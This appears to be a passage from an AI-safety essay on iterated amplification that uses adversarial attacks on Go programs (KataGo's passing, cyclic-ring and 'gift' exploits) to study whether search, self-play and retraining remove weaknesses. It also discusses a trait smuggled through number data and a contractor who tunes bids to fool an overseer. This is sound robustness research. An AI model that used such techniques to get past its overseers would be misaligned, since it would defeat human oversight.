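None of these chains included an overseer. The number filter was a crude substitute. It rejected every answer containing a word, and the owl preference still got through, so an overseer who discards every suspicious answer might still pass on a broad trait. But an overseer also writes the final answers herself. The owl signal lay in small peculiarities of the numbers the teacher chose, and it might be lost if she combined three subanswers and reported the total in her own words. An experimenter could test this by having a person or an unrelated model rewrite the data between generations.

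An average rate can also understate the danger from an attacker. In the tenth generation, 21 percent of answers mentioned an owl, but these answers were concentrated in 6 to 9 of each model's 20 questions, where the rate was 58 percent. Picking out the successful questions afterwards inflates this figure somewhat, but an attacker, such as a contractor who tries out many versions of his bid, selects in the same way.

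## Go programs, which run the whole loop

Go programs combine the steps that the earlier experiments tested separately. Each network learns to copy a stronger system built from itself, and training repeats this many times. Researchers have attacked the networks alone, the stronger systems, and networks from different stages of training.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

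### A network that copies its own search

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano called AlphaGo Zero "a nice proof-of-concept" for his approach. Its network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 steps through possible continuations, using the network's outputs to decide which ones to explore and to judge how good they are. The network is then trained to predict the move that the search selects. The search is the amplification step, and the training is the distillation step. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network a better target.

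KataGo trains in much the same way. Each step of its search starts from the current board and follows one line of play until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. When it is KataGo's turn at a position x, the search goes to the next position c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimate of KataGo's chances over c and the positions the search has examined beyond it. π(c) is the probability the network gives to the move leading to c. S(x) and S(c) count the steps the search has spent on each position and what follows it, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high π(c) that the search has hardly explored, and it shrinks as S(c) grows. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the moves that are worst for KataGo. After the search, KataGo usually plays the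 move it has explored most.

Researchers measure search in visits, or steps per move. With a single visit, KataGo relies on the network's initial output and plays like a weak professional. With more than 128, it is probably stronger than any human.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that Go has a true score, which the planner lacks. KataGo learns to estimate its chances of winning from the results of games against itself. Commenters on Christiano's essay pointed out that somebody wins a game of Go even if both players move at random, and one accepted that this makes AlphaGo Zero more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general.

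KataGo also has no human overseer who could fall for a threat or a clever argument, or notice that a result looks odd. Its search runs the network on thousands of possible future positions, and the network sees the whole board each time. In meta-execution, each copy reads only a fragment of the input.

Go is therefore a test of whether extra computation removes weaknesses, but not of whether a sceptical person or asking small questions would. Go's true score should make its loop safer than the planner's, so a weakness that persists in Go is a bad sign for her.

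### Two attacks on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) trained small networks to beat KataGo by playing against frozen copies of it. The attackers could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but they couldn't see its weights. They lose to amateurs, so they must be exploiting something specific to KataGo.

The first attacker claims one corner and leaves a few stones scattered through KataGo's territory. KataGo treats these stones as dead and passes. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game. Under the rules KataGo trained on, the scattered stones prevent it from scoring that territory. After its last move, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. This attack won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computation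 used to train KataGo.

A small amount of search was enough to stop the attack. Its win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo used eight visits. An attacker that simulated both KataGo's network and its search won 88 percent of games at eight visits, but only 8 percent at 16. Neither version could beat KataGo at 32 or more visits.

The search formula suggests why. If KataGo considers passing, the opponent can end the game by passing too, and the search then uses the true result instead of the network's estimate. Suppose the network first gives the pass a 99.5 percent chance of winning, and the next nine visits all follow the opponent's pass to a lost game. The average falls to about 10 percent, and the search turns to other moves.

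Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevents KataGo from passing until passing can't affect the result, and trained a second attacker against this version. This attacker exploits a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounding the ring and capturing it. A person who had played for a few months could probably save the stones. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

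This cyclic attack also works on KataGo without the extra rule. It won all 1,000 games against the network alone and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. In smaller tests of 50 games each, it won 82 percent at a million visits and 72 percent at ten million, where KataGo can take more than an hour per move.

### How far search works as a filter

The first attacker trained only against KataGo without search, while the second went on to practise against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits. Because of this difference, their results don't establish that search removes one kind of weakness but not the other. An attacker that practised against search might have found a passing trick that works despite it.

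The second attacker's training history shows how much this practice matters. After 220 million training steps, it could reliably beat the network without search by trapping large groups that were short of liberties, but it won almost no games against 4,096 visits. It then moved on to rings, and still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps. It learned only towards the end to set traps that KataGo had to detect several moves ahead.

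A Go expert on the team measured how many moves before the capture KataGo had its last chance to save the game. In games that an older version of the attacker won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the average was 6.4 moves. In games that the final version won at ten million visits, it was 8.4. Each extra move greatly increases the search needed to find the trap. If three replies are worth considering at every turn, there are 729 possible sequences of six moves and 6,561 of eight. The search skips unpromising sequences, but it relies on the network to identify them, and the network evaluates the ring as safe.

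More search can still help in a particular position. The expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each where it could have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

Whether an attack survives consultation therefore depends partly on what the attacker practised against. An attack developed on M₀ alone may fail against the planner who consults M₀, which makes s look low. A contractor who submits bids to the planner every year is practising on the whole overseer, so he ends up with attacks that get past her. The earlier estimate of 0.19 for OpenAI's reasoning models may be too low for the same reason, because the testers found those prompts against versions that did less reasoning.

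### A correction that never reached the network

Without search, KataGo's network lost nearly every game to the passing attack, even though it had been trained throughout to copy a system that resisted the attack. During training, KataGo chose its moves with searches of between 100 and 1,500 visits, depending on the stage of training and the type of search, and the passing attack stops working at 32 visits.

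Wang and colleagues suspect that the attacker's games are very different from those KataGo plays against itself. If so, the search could have corrected the network's mistake of passing among the attacker's scattered stones, but such positions never came up in training.

M₁ could fail to learn the planner's scepticism in the same way. Even if she would reject any cost estimate distorted by a mention of the autumn timetable, M₁ can't learn this from her records unless some of the bids contain the phrase. If M₁ reacts to the phrase anyway, the weakness is included in a in the earlier count, even though its s is zero.

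The cyclic attack is worse in this respect. It beats KataGo at 4,096 visits, which is more than KataGo used in training. Even if rings had often come up in self-play, the search would have led to many of the wrong moves, so only the game results could have corrected the network.

### From early networks to late ones

KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so researchers can see how long a weakness lasts. Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints 39, 127 and 505. Checkpoint 505 was the strongest at the time. Checkpoint 39 had learned from 0.2 percent as much data as checkpoint 505, and checkpoint 127 from 42 percent as much. All three played without search and with the rule against early passing.

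An attack that worked on checkpoint 505 also worked well on checkpoint 127, but not on checkpoint 39. An attack from early in the attacker's training that beat checkpoint 39 did not work well on checkpoint 127 or 505. So the cyclic weakness persisted while the amount of training data more than doubled, and whatever the early attack exploited had disappeared or changed by checkpoint 127.

Checkpoint 39 may not have been any better at judging rings, though. The team's expert noticed that when it is far ahead, it makes many defensive moves, including unnecessary ones, and that some of these happen to save the group under attack. Human beginners do the same. A later network that plays more efficiently loses this accidental protection.

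An attack can also fail on an older network because the attacker has specialised against a newer one, as happened with the passing attack. For much of its training, the attacker won more than 90 percent of its games against both checkpoint 127 and checkpoint 505. As it trained further against checkpoint 505, its win rate against checkpoint 127 fell to about 22 percent. The later results alone would give the false impression that the two networks had little in common.

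Ordinary training did make KataGo more resistant to cruder attacks. Wang and colleagues tried an attacker that plays random moves as close to the edge of the board as it can. Without search, checkpoint 127 lost every game to it, while checkpoint 505 lost 45 percent of its games as black. The attacks that kept working from one checkpoint to the next were the ones that took effort to find, and random testing is least likely to catch those.

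These comparisons can't show whether the later network inherited the cyclic weakness or developed it independently. The three networks have 6, 20 and 40 blocks of layers, so KataGo's developers can't simply have continued training the same weights. But all three learned from self-play games from the same series of programs.

### The same flaw in other programs

Programs from outside the series help separate these explanations. Without further training, the cyclic attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, or 6.1 percent, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, or 3.5 percent. The attacker was at a disadvantage because it kept predicting the moves KataGo would make, and its opponents repeatedly played different ones.

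A person could adapt the attack much better. The team's Go expert studied the attacker's games and learned to set up rings without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo-based program on a public Go server. He also beat that program after giving it nine free stones at the start. Other players have used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

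The exact moves that trap KataGo rarely trap Leela Zero, but the general strategy works against both, so the low transfer rates understate how widely the weakness is shared. Similarly, a developer who tested M₁ only with the wording that fooled M₀ could miss a weakness the two models share.

The clearest evidence comes from a Go program that learned entirely from its own games, so it could not have inherited a weakness from another program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) trained it for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* to test whether rings fool KataGo because of its architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring regions. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspected that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. On a ring, it might keep counting the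 same liberties as it goes round. The new program instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The new program had the same weakness. The original cyclic attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5 percent of their games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, a setting at which the program plays at least as well as top human players. Another team combined the two architectures and got a program that was more robust but still vulnerable.

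Because the transformer learned from neither KataGo's weights nor its games, it must have developed the flaw independently. Both programs were trained by self-play, which Tseng and colleagues think is the likely cause, though they can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. A program that only meets an opponent with its own strength and habits may never explore the positions it misjudges. Earlier work also fits the self-play explanation. Wang and colleagues cite Timbers and colleagues (2022), who used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero and won 90 percent of games when the replica played without search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits.

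This supports the earlier concern that M₁ could develop M₀'s flaws independently, even if developers train it from fresh weights on cleaned data.

### Retraining against known attacks

Developers can also look for attacks and train the program to resist them, which is roughly what Christiano and Hubinger hope an overseer will do for M₁. Go is a good place to try this because the attacks are easy to recognise once someone has found them.

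The rule against early passing was the simplest repair, and the passing attacker lost every game against the repaired program. But the rule created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass, which the rule often prevents the repaired program from doing. Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the repaired program, although it lost to the original KataGo.

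KataGo's developers tried to teach it about rings instead. Beginning in December 2022, they started about one in 1,250 of its training games from positions, hand-picked by David Wu, in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original cyclic attacker won only 5.9 percent of games against the newest network when the network played without search, and none of 400 when it played with search. Training had changed how the network processes rings. When the researchers compared two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken one, the older network's activations differed sharply in a few places. The retrained network's response to the complete ring had shifted in those same places, much as it would if the ring were broken.

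After further training against the new networks, the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a different part of the board. Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own, the vision transformer and repeated rounds of attack and defence. The table gives the results for newly trained attackers.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Games the attack won |
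|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
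| KataGo after nine rounds | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, adapted | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use rings, KataGo gives up two stones to set up the recapture of one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. In February 2024, the developers added examples of the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network still lost more than half its games to the larger rings.

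That is the newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so their results don't show how networks from 2025 or 2026 would fare. People still rely on KataGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses its output to measure the tension in a position, and reports that the measurements hardly change between 20 and 200 visits. But that test used KataGo's self-play games, in which rings are rare, so it isn't evidence that the weakness is gone.

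#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues began with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it could resist the latest attacker, with 18 percent of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95 percent of the time at 256 visits, and with moderate search it kept beating the earlier ones. Yet the ninth attacker won 42 percent of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. Training that attacker took only 26 percent as much computation as training the final KataGo. All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside in ways a person would hardly notice. KataGo had learned to defend against particular rings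 without learning the general principle.

New attackers could usually beat older versions of KataGo too, and the ninth attacker beat every version, even when KataGo used a lot of search. This suggests that most of the weaknesses it exploited had been there from the beginning and that no round of retraining had fixed them. The passing rule is a counterexample, since that repair introduced a new weakness.

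The researchers also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, starting from an early version of the original cyclic attacker. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits after using less than 5 percent of the defended program's computation. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 percent, and it had stopped improving. Once the original attacker could beat the undefended KataGo at low visits, it had quickly learned to beat it at high ones. Nine rounds of retraining seem to have made the search better at filtering out attacks, at least from an attacker that hadn't played the intermediate versions.

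#### What it costs to attack and defend

Christiano measures security by how hard an attack is to find, and on that measure retraining helped. The original cyclic attacker needed about 1,200 days of computation on one graphics processor to win 94 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Against the retrained KataGo of May 2023, it needed almost as much computation again to reach 47 percent. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that winning 90 percent would take about 10,000 days. If they are right, a few months of adding ring positions multiplied the computation needed for a reliable attack by around eight. That is a substantial gain, but an attacker could still manage it, since the 2022 version of KataGo took about 15,900 days of computation.

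Defending against a known attack takes much less computation than finding it. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore think developers may be able to protect a Go program completely by training it against a large enough collection of attacks. Developers would need a way to find varied attacks with less computation, or a program that learns more from each one.

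All of this retraining relied on the true score. David Wu had to find positions in which KataGo was in danger, but he didn't have to work out the right answer to each one. KataGo played each one to the end, and the results corrected its estimates. The city's developers would have no such score to correct M₀'s cost estimates.
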